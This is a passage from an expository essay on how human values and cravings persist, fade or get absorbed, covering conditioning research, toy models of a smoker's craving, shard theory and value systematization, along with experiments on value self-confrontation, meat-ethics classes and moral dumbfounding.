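*Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* describes two ways a response can return besides moving house. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after an unexpected encounter with the original outcome, as when a person who has stopped fearing a tone receives an unannounced shock and then fears the tone again. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) also examines resurgence in humans, in which an old behaviour returns when a newer one is no longer rewarded. If the smoker replaced cigarettes with walks and then sprained her ankle, resurgence would bring back her habit of reaching for the packet.

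Spontaneous recovery is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that desires fade through disuse. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* models how extinguished fears come back, and explains spontaneous recovery by assuming that the inhibition decays. On that assumption, time weakens the inhibition but not the fear. Learned responses also spread easily to new settings, while extinction tends not to, so someone who has overcome a craving in her own kitchen may feel it again in a hotel bar.

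Most of this evidence concerns fears and simple rewarded actions, and it may not carry over to everything a person values. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) considers acquired incentives, things that attract us because we have experienced them together with something innately rewarding. An acquired incentive gradually stops motivating choices if the innate reward no longer comes with it. The paper leaves open whether the incentive has then lost its value or would motivate the person again in another setting. A craving like the smoker's would probably return, because it resembles the responses that psychologists have studied. There is much less evidence about whether a value such as concern for honesty would return in the same way.

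### A toy model of starvation

A small calculation shows how much depends on the effect of disuse. It is only an illustration, and all of its parameters are invented. Let *s* be the strength of the smoker's craving, from 0 to 1. A rewarding cigarette closes 30% of the gap between *s* and its maximum, and a day without one multiplies *s* by a constant:

- after a rewarded act, *s* becomes *s* + 0.3(1 − *s*);
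- after an idle day, *s* becomes (1 − *d*)*s*.

Here *d* is the fraction of the craving that fades each day through disuse. If *d* = 0, a craving that starts at 1 stays at 1, however long a perfect veto lasts.

Now let *d* = 0.02. After 100 days without smoking, the craving has fallen to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so starving it works. But if the smoker then has one cigarette and enjoys it, the craving rises to 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.39. It was last that strong around day 46, so one cigarette has undone more than seven weeks of abstinence.

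Regular lapses keep the craving from fading away. Suppose her other values keep her from smoking for 20 days at a time, but she smokes one cigarette on the day after each stretch. Twenty idle days multiply the craving by 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If *p* is its strength just after a lapse, then once the pattern has settled *p* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.56. The craving therefore moves between about 0.38 just before each cigarette and 0.56 just after it, as long as the pattern continues.

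The conditioning research suggests a different model, in which *s* does not fall, but the smoker builds up inhibition, *i*, in each place where she practises resisting. The pull she feels in that place is *s* − *i*. If *s* = 1 and *i* has reached 0.9 at home, she feels a pull of 0.1 there, but the full 1 at a friend's wedding, where she has not practised. If the inhibition fades by 5% a day once she stops practising, the pull at home rises to about 0.56 after two weeks.

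After 100 days, the smoker's craving at home would hardly distinguish these models, because the pull would be 0.13 in one and 0.1 in the other. The difference would show at the wedding, where the craving would be as weak as at home under the first model and as strong as ever under the second.

### When existing values win and when they lose

A person's existing values may overcome a new desire more easily than an old one, as a story by the writer Peli Grietzer illustrates. A man who loves mathematics studies it every evening. One evening, someone gives him ketamine, about which he knows little, and he takes it before studying. He enjoys himself but gets nothing done. Credit assignment strengthens the thought of taking ketamine before studying, because that thought led to reward. But he has also learned that ketamine ruins his work, and his love of mathematics makes him averse to taking it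 again.

Grietzer thinks this works because reinforcement is gradual, whereas a person can learn a fact in one evening. The new desire is still weak when a strong old value begins to oppose it. So people can try things fairly freely without losing their values, and they may not need sophisticated reflection to protect themselves. The desire for ketamine may not disappear, though. In the toy model, one rewarded act takes a new desire from 0 to 0.3, and if *d* = 0 it stays there permanently. The man's love of mathematics only outweighs the desire, and might stop doing so during a month when his work was going badly.

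Grietzer also proposed a test in which researchers would train an artificial agent in a game that rewards it for jumping high. They would then introduce green potions that reduce how high the agent can jump but multiply its reward enough to increase the total. He weakly expected the agent to avoid the potions after trying them, because it would already have learned to avoid anything that impaired its jumping. He allowed that the outcome might depend on whether drinking was reinforced faster than the agent learned what the potions do. He later said that he had not yet run the experiment.

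Turner tells a story in which a person's existing values fail to prevent a change they oppose. Alice, an atheist, starts dating Rick, who is religious. Their happy times together build shards in her for making Rick happy and being liked by him. Converting would do both, but her other values would oppose an open plan to change her religion for her boyfriend. Instead, she thinks of reasons to go to church with him: it's respectful, church is interesting, they will spend more time together, and she can always leave if she notices that she is being persuaded. She goes and enjoys it. The enjoyment reinforces going, a religious shard grows, and she eventually converts. Alice would not have approved of letting her desire to please Rick decide her religion, though she may approve of the desire itself.

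Turner describes this as a kind of internal deception, in which the shards concerned with Rick favour reasons that hide the plan's purpose from the rest of Alice's mind. One reader objected that no shard has private knowledge, because they all use the same model of the world. If that model predicts that going to church out of respect will lead to conversion, the reader argued, Alice's atheism should oppose going as firmly as converting. Turner replied that some planning is probably unconscious, so a prediction may affect one shard without being available to all of them. He had already said in a footnote that he was confused about how the other shards could fail to notice the plan's purpose.

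Shard theorists disagree about how clever shards are. LawrenceC reads shards as mostly repeating what has worked, which leaves little room for plotting. Udell thinks large shards can become intelligent enough to scheme against one another, and that shards may share all their concepts or only some of them. The objection would therefore apply more strongly to some minds than to others. Another critic complains that the theory begins with simple rules, such as going towards a diamond if one is nearby, and ends with negotiating agents, but explains little of what happens in between.

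A second reader of Turner's story proposed a version without the deception. In this version, Alice never plans to convert. Fragments of possible plans come to mind, and each survives or fails depending on how her existing values respond to it. Converting does badly, going to church gets a mixed response, and sitting close to Rick in a church does well, as does sitting there while privately thinking that it's all wrong. Alice combines the fragments that none of her values oppose into an outing, and repeats it until she would no longer object to converting. This account seems more plausible, since it needs only shards that react to whatever Alice is thinking about. It is also a bigger problem for the filter claim, because Alice can honestly check every step against her values and still go through the whole change.

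The man who took ketamine saw the damage the same evening and knew what had caused it. Alice, as an atheist, had nothing so definite to object to on any particular Sunday, and by the time she was seriously likely to convert, her atheism had lost much of its influence. If she now reflects on her new faith, she will use values that the faith has helped to shape, and she may well endorse it. Anyone who met her only then would find no value she didn't endorse, and might conclude that reflection had filtered out the ones she rejected.

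### Motives that do not depend on learning

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects shard theory's assumption that most of the brain's wiring starts out random. He accuses the theory of reviving the "blank slate", the idea that people acquire nearly all of their psychology from experience. Pope and Turner allow for some inherited rewards, such as the one for sugar, but Miller thinks people inherit a much richer set of motives. If he is right, people may often disapprove of desires in themselves that past rewards did not build, and withholding further rewards would not remove those desires.

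His main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 and that growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and reports that religiosity, food preferences and vegetarianism are also heritable. He also points out that some inherited motives appear late, such as sexual desires at puberty, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes supply a few simple rewards at birth and learning produces all other motives.

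Turner had already given part of an answer when a reader raised the heritability of political attitudes. He said that mathematical ability also seems heritable, yet the genome probably contains no mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly parts of the brain learn, or how they are first connected, so that people learn different things from similar experiences. This is a reasonable reply about heritability. But a heritability of 40% describes differences between people, and doesn't show whether one person's taste for meat would survive twenty years without any. Genes might make meat more rewarding for some people than for others, but their taste for it could still depend on eating it.

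Miller's broader point still holds despite the reply, because the body renews some motives by itself. A hunger striker's loss of appetite is not the weakening of an unrewarded habit, and the appetite will come back with his health. Watson's example of a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work is another likely case. He may refuse to act on them all his life without their fading. In the toy model, we could make such a motive drift towards an inherited level instead of zero. With an inherited level of 0.5 and *d* = 0.02 as before, 100 idle days would take the motive from 1 to about 0.57, and further abstinence would never take it below 0.5.

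Nobody is born wanting a cigarette, so a smoker's craving has no inherited level to return to. But Miller lists nicotine addiction among the heritable traits and attributes this to drugs being more rewarding to some brains than to others. For a smoker whose brain responds strongly to nicotine, each cigarette might close half the gap between her craving and its maximum, instead of 30%. Over 100 days without smoking, her craving would fade to 0.13, as fast as anyone else's, but one cigarette would then bring it back to 0.57.

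## How making values consistent can absorb or discard some of them

A person can also lose some of her values by making them consistent. Someone who cares about twenty separate things may look for one idea that explains most of them, then start caring about the idea instead, even if she never disapproved of any of the twenty. The AI safety writers Richard Ngo, Thane Ruthenis and Stuart Armstrong have each described how this might work. They wanted to know what would happen to an AI system's values, or how a system should interpret human values, but they took most of their examples from people. Their accounts are hypotheses, because those examples are largely everyday or invented.

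### Absorbing many values into one

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo defines the term as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A new value has to fit the values a person already holds, as a new theory has to fit the data. Ngo calls the preference for keeping those existing values "conservatism", and thinks people trade it off against simplicity.

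Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about one thing. Their view commits them to some conclusions that most people reject, so he thinks it attracts those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other people systematize less drastically. Someone with many separate worries about how humans harm nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and a child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

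Suppose a man who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian. He concludes that honesty matters only because it usually makes people better off, and he starts lying whenever a lie would be useful. Ngo uses this example to show how a value can lose most of its influence. It is a case of absorption that the filter claim would not have predicted, because the man never disapproved of honesty.

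Some of Ngo's readers doubted that the old value goes away. One argued that a simple rule someone writes down as his values is only a map of them, and that he will probably feel bad when he follows the map against his real values. Another suspected that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a confused verbal part that conflicts with the rest of them and sometimes suppresses it. If these readers are right, the man still values honesty but is suppressing it. We could test this by asking him to tell a useful lie to a friend's face and seeing how much he minded.

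Ngo also describes the opposite process, "value concretization", in which a person's values become narrower, as when someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mainly about a few particular friends. The two processes can combine to remove a value that does not fit. For example, a woman might have six values, five of which turn out to be special cases of reducing suffering. The sixth is her love of her home town's football club. A full description of what she cares about now has two items instead of six, so dropping the club would shorten it by half rather than a sixth. If her mind favours simplicity, she may lose her love of the club, even though it is as strong as before and none of her other values conflicts with it.

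Ngo accepts that this is very speculative. He also notes that people systematize their morals much more than their other preferences, and rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. A craving for cigarettes is more like a taste in food than a moral conviction, so a smoker may never try to systematize it.

### Inferring the goal behind a habit

Ruthenis had earlier given a more mechanical account, which he called "value compilation", in *Value Formation* (2022). His imagined agent starts with a large number of learned habits, much like the shards of shard theory. Later it develops a general ability to solve problems and applies this ability to itself, in four steps:

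1. It observes when each habit operates and what the habit tends to bring about, and infers a goal for each.
2. If pursuing two of these goals reliably controls some third thing, it guesses that the third thing was the purpose of both.
3. It adopts that purpose as a goal of its own, about as strong as the two earlier goals together.
4. It stops caring about the two earlier goals.

Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and learned to love expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that what he really values is owning things that signal high status. He still enjoys the cars and pillows, but he would now swap them for yachts and champagne without hesitation. That swap would have made no sense to him as a boy.

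Only the fourth step affects whether values survive, and it needs a cause. Ruthenis suggests that in people the older desires may die out because the reinforcement they would have received goes to the newer one. When the man enjoys being seen in his car, the enjoyment now strengthens his concern for status instead of his love of cars. But his old tastes would then fade only if disuse weakens them, and he might still want a silk pillow even when nobody could see it.

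A person can also reverse the process by separating a desire into the simpler ones that formed it. When a desire to smoke conflicts with a concern for health, Ruthenis expects the stronger to suppress the other. But the smoker might work out that her desire combined a wish to relax under stress with a wish to feel cool, and satisfy both with what he calls a "fabulous fidget toy". He admits that the example isn't quite realistic, and it doesn't account for nicotine addiction.

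He thinks something similar happens when a belief behind a value collapses. A man who loses his faith may decide he had cared about God because he wanted a higher purpose or a sense of belonging, and look for those elsewhere. Armstrong describes a less orderly outcome in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). His imagined believer thinks it is fine to eat pigs because they have no souls, but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If he stops believing in souls, he might give up pork because pigs can suffer, or he might drop his objection to liposuction. He might also decide that eating pork and avoiding liposuction are natural and traditional, and go on as before. Armstrong says people often do this when they can't justify their values.

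### Why the order of experience matters

Ruthenis illustrates the effect of the order in which a person discovers her reactions with an example about spiders. She has three equally strong reactions: she likes looking at them, she likes learning about their biology, and she wants to flee when one is near. She lives where spiders are rare, so she knows them through pictures and articles, and she combines the first two reactions into a general liking for spiders. Then she moves to a country where they are common and discovers her fear. She may decide that she likes spiders from a distance, or she may suppress the fear entirely because it conflicts with the liking she has already adopted.

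If she had grown up among spiders, all three reactions would have had an equal chance to shape her view. Ruthenis thinks she might then have concluded that spiders are quite neat but freak her out. The reactions are equally strong in both stories, two in favour of spiders and one against, but in the first story she had settled her opinion before the fear could count. Even if she later got used to spiders, the fear might return, as other extinguished fears can.

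The way someone first hears about a choice can have a similar effect. In Armstrong's post, a man who has never thought about liposuction turns against it if it is first described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if it is first described as a way for efficient people to optimise. Ruthenis allows that people can correct some of these accidents by going back to their original urges and recombining them. He thinks an AI system might do this more reliably if its original habits stayed fixed after training, because it could still consult them.

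Ruthenis argues that learned habits that influence a person's thinking have an advantage in surviving. A believer in spirits may refuse to consider any picture of the world without them. Someone else may reject any line of thought that ends with her hating her friends. A person may also stop resolving conflicts among her values at some point and accept those that remain, which is how Ruthenis explains people who stick to moral rules. A habit of folding blankets in a particular way has no such influence. So a value may survive because it stops a person from examining it, whether or not it would pass the examination. A smoker who changes the subject whenever anyone mentions lung cancer is protecting her craving in this way.

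Ruthenis assumes that deliberate problem-solving gradually takes control from the habits. Turner praised *Value Formation* but said he didn't see why the habits would lose control. If they keep it, a person's conclusions about her values may leave much of her behaviour unchanged.

### Why would anyone switch to a simpler value?

By the time Ngo published his own account, Ruthenis had moved away from this one. In a comment on *Value systematization*, he asked why a mind that cares about X, Y and Z would choose to care about a simpler W instead. If W leads to the same choices, switching achieves nothing. If it leads to different choices, a mind that still cares about X, Y and Z has a reason not to switch.

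Ruthenis came to think that broad values start as shortcuts. Suppose a woman cares about her friends Alice and Bob. When she thinks about economic policy, she can't work out how each tax would affect them, so she aims to help people in general. A perfect reasoner would remember that this was a means of helping Alice and Bob, and would occasionally check that it still did. But people forget, and he thinks those who often reason on a large scale gradually come to care about the shortcut for its own sake. He thinks this is how someone might move from moral rules to utilitarianism.

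Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check anything against. A person who values both honesty and kindness may not know how to choose when they conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. Many people say that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks for the same purpose. They also say that it makes no moral difference whether one does a thing by lever or by hand. They can't keep all three opinions without drawing some further distinction. Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense. On his view, people must either keep their old values and accept the gaps in them, or adopt a simpler value and let the meaning of the old ones change.

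Ruthenis pointed out that people facing such conflicts hesitate, work out which value weighs more, and eventually choose, so we can describe them as adding up the weights. Ngo answered that the weights are then vague instead. Two rules rarely clash, so a person's past choices are weak evidence of the exact weights, and a small difference in the weights could reverse the decision.

Ruthenis and Ngo also argued about whether understanding more of the world changes what a person values in it. Ruthenis imagined someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and argued that learning what the machine is for would give him no reason to want anything different. Ngo replied that if the gear kept repairing itself with new material, it would become unclear what counted as the same gear, and it might be simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis thought that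 someone who made this change would be discovering what he had valued all along.

Two other readers suggested ways to settle conflicts without any broader value. One asked why people shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as they often do. The other proposed adding exceptions, so that honesty gives way to kindness in some cases and not in others, much as a chess player's rules become more finely graded with experience. These suggestions weaken Ngo's argument. A conflict between honesty and kindness gives a person a reason to want a way to decide, but she can decide by feeling or by exception and keep both values. She would need a strong taste for simplicity to prefer W to a growing list of exceptions. Ruthenis similarly said that such a taste would have to overpower the values it displaced, and he doubted that it is very strong in people. Ngo also observed that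 some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, which suggests that the process depends on temperament.

Ngo and Ruthenis agree that people sometimes come to care about W for its own sake, but their explanations differ on when this should happen. If Ngo is right, the change should tend to follow conflicts that people could not settle using their old values, as when a nurse repeatedly has to choose between patients. If Ruthenis is right, a health economist who thinks about whole populations every day could make the same change without ever facing a painful choice. Neither cites data that would show which explanation is correct.

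### Deleting a value that always loses

In the same exchange, Ruthenis described how an agent might discard a value without replacing it with a broader one. He imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would lose both his money and his power if he did. If his love of money has a weight of 5, his love of power 4 and the urge to kill 3, the urge is always outweighed by 9 to 3. Deleting it would change none of his actions and would save him the effort of considering it. Ruthenis suggested that the psychopath might condition himself to get rid of it.

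Now suppose the urge sometimes rises to 10. It would then win by 10 to 9, so deleting it would change what he does. Ruthenis thinks an efficient agent would instead keep a version of the urge that operates only when it is strong enough to win. The man would no longer feel the mild urges, but the murderous ones would remain unchanged.

The argument also requires that the man's other values weigh against the urge in every situation he will ever face. If he could kill someone without losing money or power, nothing would weigh against the urge, and a weight of 3 would be enough for him to act on it. Similarly, a smoker's concern for her health and money might outweigh her craving every day, but it wouldn't if somebody invented a free and harmless cigarette.

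Whether a value is pruned depends on whether it affects the agent's decisions, not on whether the agent approves of it. A woman might be proud of her wish to learn the cello, but if her work and her children always came first, then by the same reasoning, she should delete that wish. The argument also explains only why an agent might want to remove a value, but people can't delete a desire just by deciding to.

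### Adjusting each value by the approval of the others

The pruning argument treats a value as either kept or deleted. Armstrong instead proposed raising or lowering each value's weight, depending on whether the person's other values support or oppose it. He wanted a way for an AI system to derive one consistent set of goals from a person's inconsistent values. His formula therefore doesn't describe a process in the person's brain, but it shows how the filter claim could be expressed as arithmetic.

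Each value *v* has a weight *W*(*v*) from 0 to 100. The endorsement *e*(*u*, *v*) measures how far value *u* supports having value *v*, from −1 for complete disapproval to 1 for complete approval. No value can endorse itself. As Armstrong describes the calculation, we put the values in some order, leave the first as it is, and adjust each later one by the values that come before it:

*A*(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σ *e*(*u*, *v*) × *A*(*u*)).

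Here *A*(*v*) is the adjusted weight, and the sum runs over every value *u* that comes earlier in the order. We then repeat the calculation for every possible order and average the results.

Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 60, her concern for her health 50, and her belief in living for the moment 40. Her concern for health disapproves of the craving completely (−1), and living for the moment half disapproves of worrying about health (−0.5). All the other endorsements are zero. Three values have six possible orders:

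| Order | Craving | Health | Living for the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, health, moment | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Craving, moment, health | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Health, craving, moment | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Health, moment, craving | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Moment, craving, health | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Moment, health, craving | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 38.3 | 40 | 40 |

The craving began as her strongest value and is now narrowly the weakest, but it keeps almost two thirds of its weight. This is partly because living for the moment weakens the value that opposes the craving. Averaging over the orders also limits the loss, because the craving comes first in a third of them, and in those nothing can reduce it. Even if both other values opposed it completely, its average weight would be at least 20.

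A separate part of the proposal can remove a goal entirely. Armstrong distinguishes wanting to be fat from not wanting to care about one's weight. The second attitude weakens the goal of being slim, and can reduce it to zero, but does not make being fat a goal. In his earlier *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he assumed that higher-order preferences overrule lower ones, so that a prejudice a person does not want to have counts as a bias. Under that rule, the smoker's disapproval would cancel her craving completely, even though her values are the same in both calculations.

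Values that endorse each other in a circle cause a further problem. Suppose a man's pride and vengefulness each have a weight of 20 and fully endorse each other, while his kindness has a weight of 30 and no connection with either. If we adjusted pride and vengefulness at the same time, each increase in one would raise the other, and the weights would grow without limit. Armstrong's ordering prevents this. Whichever comes first stays at 20 and the other rises to 40, so each averages 30 over the two possible orders. But each then matches his kindness, although nothing outside the pair supports them.

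Circular disapproval also causes trouble. If pride and vengefulness each started at 20 and fully disapproved of each other, Armstrong's method would give each an average of 10. One reader suggested adjusting values in repeated rounds instead, and noted that the results might never settle. They don't settle in this example, because each value reduces the other to 0 in the first round. In the second, neither has any weight with which to disapprove, so both return to 20 and the cycle repeats.

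Armstrong chose his formula because it gives an answer in such cases, and said there was "no real insight" in it. Other methods have drawbacks too. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) compared two methods of making inconsistent preferences consistent against seven criteria, and found that two of the criteria are incompatible, so no method can satisfy all seven.

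## Experiments that make people reflect on their values

Psychologists usually study reflection by having people think about their values for anything from a few minutes to an hour, then recording what they say or do afterwards. In several of these experiments, reflection seems to filter people's values. In others, people keep a judgement after losing every reason they gave for it, or come to approve of an opinion they rejected minutes earlier.

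### Showing people a conflict in their own values

In 1966, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach began a series of experiments at Michigan State University on what people do when they become dissatisfied with themselves. He told people about an inconsistency that he thought they already had but hadn't noticed. Other researchers created inconsistency by getting people to act against their attitudes, or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. According to Rokeach's theory, the inconsistency that matters is between how a person sees herself and how she thinks she has behaved. Noticing it makes her dissatisfied with herself, which leads her to change her values. The theory adds a claim that Frankfurt and Watson left out, that disapproving of oneself can change what one values.

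In the best-known version, students ranked eighteen values in order of importance. The experimenter then showed them the average ranking at their university, which put freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students there cared about their own freedom but not other people's. He added that opponents of civil rights had the widest gap between the two values. Afterwards, the students who had heard this ranked equality a few places higher than a control group did, and more of them answered a letter inviting them to join a civil rights organisation. Hollen found in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change* that an induced change in the ranking of a single value lasted at least a month, and cites earlier changes that lasted a year or more.

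That is a long-lasting effect for such a short exercise, but we can't tell from a ranking whether any value has weakened. If equality moves from eleventh place to eighth, the three values it passes each drop one place, even if the student cares about them as much as ever. People also rank values by how important they consider them, which is close to Watson's narrow sense of "value", so a student could sincerely move equality up to third place while his first-order values stayed the same. The letters are better evidence, since joining an organisation costs money, but they show only that a value the students approved of had gained influence, not that one they disapproved of had lost any.

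It is also unclear whether noticing the contradiction caused the change. McLellan divided the procedure into three parts, which were feedback on a student's own rankings, feedback on her peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation, which is meant to make her aware of the inconsistency. A student might have ranked equality higher because she disliked what she had learned about herself, or because she wanted to resemble supporters of civil rights. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm* considers whether people change their rankings because they feel judged. When one researcher replaced freedom with happiness in the script, students still ranked equality higher, though their attitudes to civil rights did not change. So the conflict between freedom and equality may not have been necessary for the change in rankings.

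Grube's *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change* (1976) examines the hypothesis that self-confrontation can change a person's values only in ways that protect or raise her self-esteem. If so, it would push a man who is proud of his ruthlessness to become more ruthless. The result would depend on what people already liked about themselves, as in Hume's account of self-approval.

Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Milton Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method outside the laboratory in a study published as *The Great American Values Test* (1984). They produced a half-hour television programme that invited viewers to compare their values with those of other Americans, and in 1979 all three commercial networks showed it at the same time in one part of eastern Washington. They used a nearby city that did not receive the broadcast as a comparison. Some weeks later, residents received letters asking for donations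 to causes related to equality and the environment. People who watched the whole programme without interruption gave several times as much as people who hadn't watched it, and also ranked the relevant values higher.

The donations make the result more convincing than a questionnaire alone would, because the donors did not know that the letters were part of a study. But people chose whether to watch and whether to let the telephone interrupt them. Those who watched half an hour of television about equality may already have been more generous towards such causes. The comparison city helps with this problem only if we compare everyone in both cities, including people who did not watch.

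A field experiment on dieting is closer to the smoker's case. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports a preliminary finding that successful dieters valued wisdom above happiness more than unsuccessful dieters did. The researchers then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to value self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The self-confrontation group lost more weight over two months and kept it off for another year. Changes in the participants' value rankings suggested that they lost weight because wisdom had become more important to them relative to happiness.

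This experiment used random assignment and measured a physical outcome, weight, and the effect lasted fourteen months. But a change in weight cannot show whether the dieters wanted foods like cake less or had become better at refusing them.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

The best record of everyday behaviour comes from a teaching experiment at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could choose to watch an eleven-minute video. The other did the same with an article and video on giving to charity. Singer, a well-known defender of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group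 to buy much less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, partly because his earlier research had found little sign that studying ethics changes how professional ethicists behave.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% in the group that had discussed meat and still 52% in the group that had discussed charity. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

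Assignment was only partly random. Students signed up for discussion groups without knowing the topics, and in one term the researchers filled paired groups at the same rate, but they could not in the other. The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, so students might have been responding to a likeable vegetarian as much as to Rachels's argument.

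*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second study that addressed some of these doubts. The researchers taught the material to 730 students, most of whom had teaching assistants who ate meat, and showed the video to about half. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the video and those who did not. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat purchases fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while the share stayed about the same for 226 students who had not taken the classes. Students with meat-eating assistants cut down about as much as those with vegetarian assistants.

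The video may have affected behaviour more than opinion. Among students who saw it, meat fell from 51% to 37% of the larger purchases. Among those who only read and talked, it fell from 50% to 47%, which could easily be chance, although a smaller decline across all their purchases was narrowly statistically significant. Brandt would have expected vivid facts to have more effect than abstract ones, but each condition had fewer than sixty students, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

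Few of the students became vegetarians. In the first study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues examined every transaction by the 38 students who had at least five larger purchases after the class and rarely bought meat, and found one clear convert to vegetarianism. The overall decline came from many students eating slightly less meat.

Changes of opinion also seem to explain only part of this decline. After the class in the second study, students who agreed that eating meat was unethical bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for those who didn't agree. The proportion who agreed had risen by 17 percentage points. If each newly persuaded student's purchases had dropped by the full 15 points that separated the two groups, the overall share of purchases with meat would have fallen by 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points, but it fell by 9. This calculation is crude, and careless questionnaire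 answers would make the 15-point figure understate the real gap. Still, Schwitzgebel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the weak correlation of −0.13 between opinion and meat purchases in their first study.

They suggest that the class could have changed students' beliefs, plans, or spontaneous reactions to food. Only a change in spontaneous reactions, such as finding ham less appealing, would clearly count as erosion. Neither study measured how much students wanted meat.

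In another part of the first experiment, each student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had recently added attractive vegan dishes. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and in each group 10% of those who used one chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. The researchers treat this result as inconclusive because so few students took part, but it is a reason not to assume that the change on the meal cards would appear wherever the students ate.

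The charity group also showed that a moral argument can backfire. These students had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries, but were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending. They may have resented the argument, or realized how much they would have to give up.

The effect on meat purchases lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow their second group for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants. They also describe a study by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, who gave 215 students at Occidental College a talk about either the effects of meat on health and the climate or economic inequality. Among students who heard the talk about meat, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But in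 2023, Jalil's team found in a longer set of dining records that these students ate less meat for three years. It is therefore uncertain how long one lesson can affect someone's diet. Jalil's study also mixed ethical reasons for eating less meat with self-interested ones.

### Reinterpreting a feeling

The meat experiments gave people reasons and let them decide how to respond. In *Gut Check*, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2014) instead worked directly on a feeling, disgust. They studied "reappraisal", which means changing an emotion by thinking differently about its cause. A medical student, for example, might get through her first dissection by concentrating on the anatomy. They suspected that disgust influences liberals' moral judgements less than conservatives' because liberals reappraise it more often.

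In their first two surveys, people who tended to reappraise disgust were less conservative, even after allowing for how easily disgusted they were. In another study, liberals condemned a disgusting act less than conservatives did, to the extent that they had reappraised their first reaction. These results are correlations, but the last study was an experiment. Participants watched a video of men kissing, and some were told to reappraise their emotional reactions. Conservatives told to do this then expressed more support for same-sex marriage than other conservatives, and their views were statistically equivalent to those of liberals.

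If a feeling supports a moral judgement, changing the feeling may therefore change the judgement. But a person who has calmed her disgust on instruction may feel it again the next time she sees two men kiss, when nobody is telling her how to think. The conservatives in the experiment were following an instruction and may not have disapproved of their disgust. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

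The link from disgust to moral judgement is also in dispute. Chapman (2018) cites a 2015 meta-analysis of many experiments as suggesting that incidental disgust has at most a weak effect on moral judgements. Incidental disgust comes from something unrelated to the judgement, such as a bad smell in the room where someone is filling in a questionnaire. In Feinberg's experiment, the disgust concerned the thing people were judging, so the two findings are compatible. But they suggest that removing a feeling will often leave the moral objection in place.

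### Judgements that outlast their reasons

A famous set of interviews seems to show people keeping a value after reflection has removed all their reasons for it. In an unpublished manuscript from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described asking thirty students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. The pair use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the danger of deformed children, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, he pointed out that there hadn't been any. Many ran out of reasons and still condemned the couple, sometimes saying they couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding".

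Later researchers disagreed about how often dumbfounding happens. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that many people think sex between the siblings probably would do harm, whatever the interviewer stipulates, or that it was reckless even if it turned out well. Once the researchers set aside people who had such reasons, almost nobody was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people can offer a reason without relying on it. Some people who said the siblings were wrong to risk harm did not object to other activities in which adults risk harming each other, and some could not state the principle until the researchers offered it. The rate of dumbfounding therefore depends on how strictly one defines having a reason.

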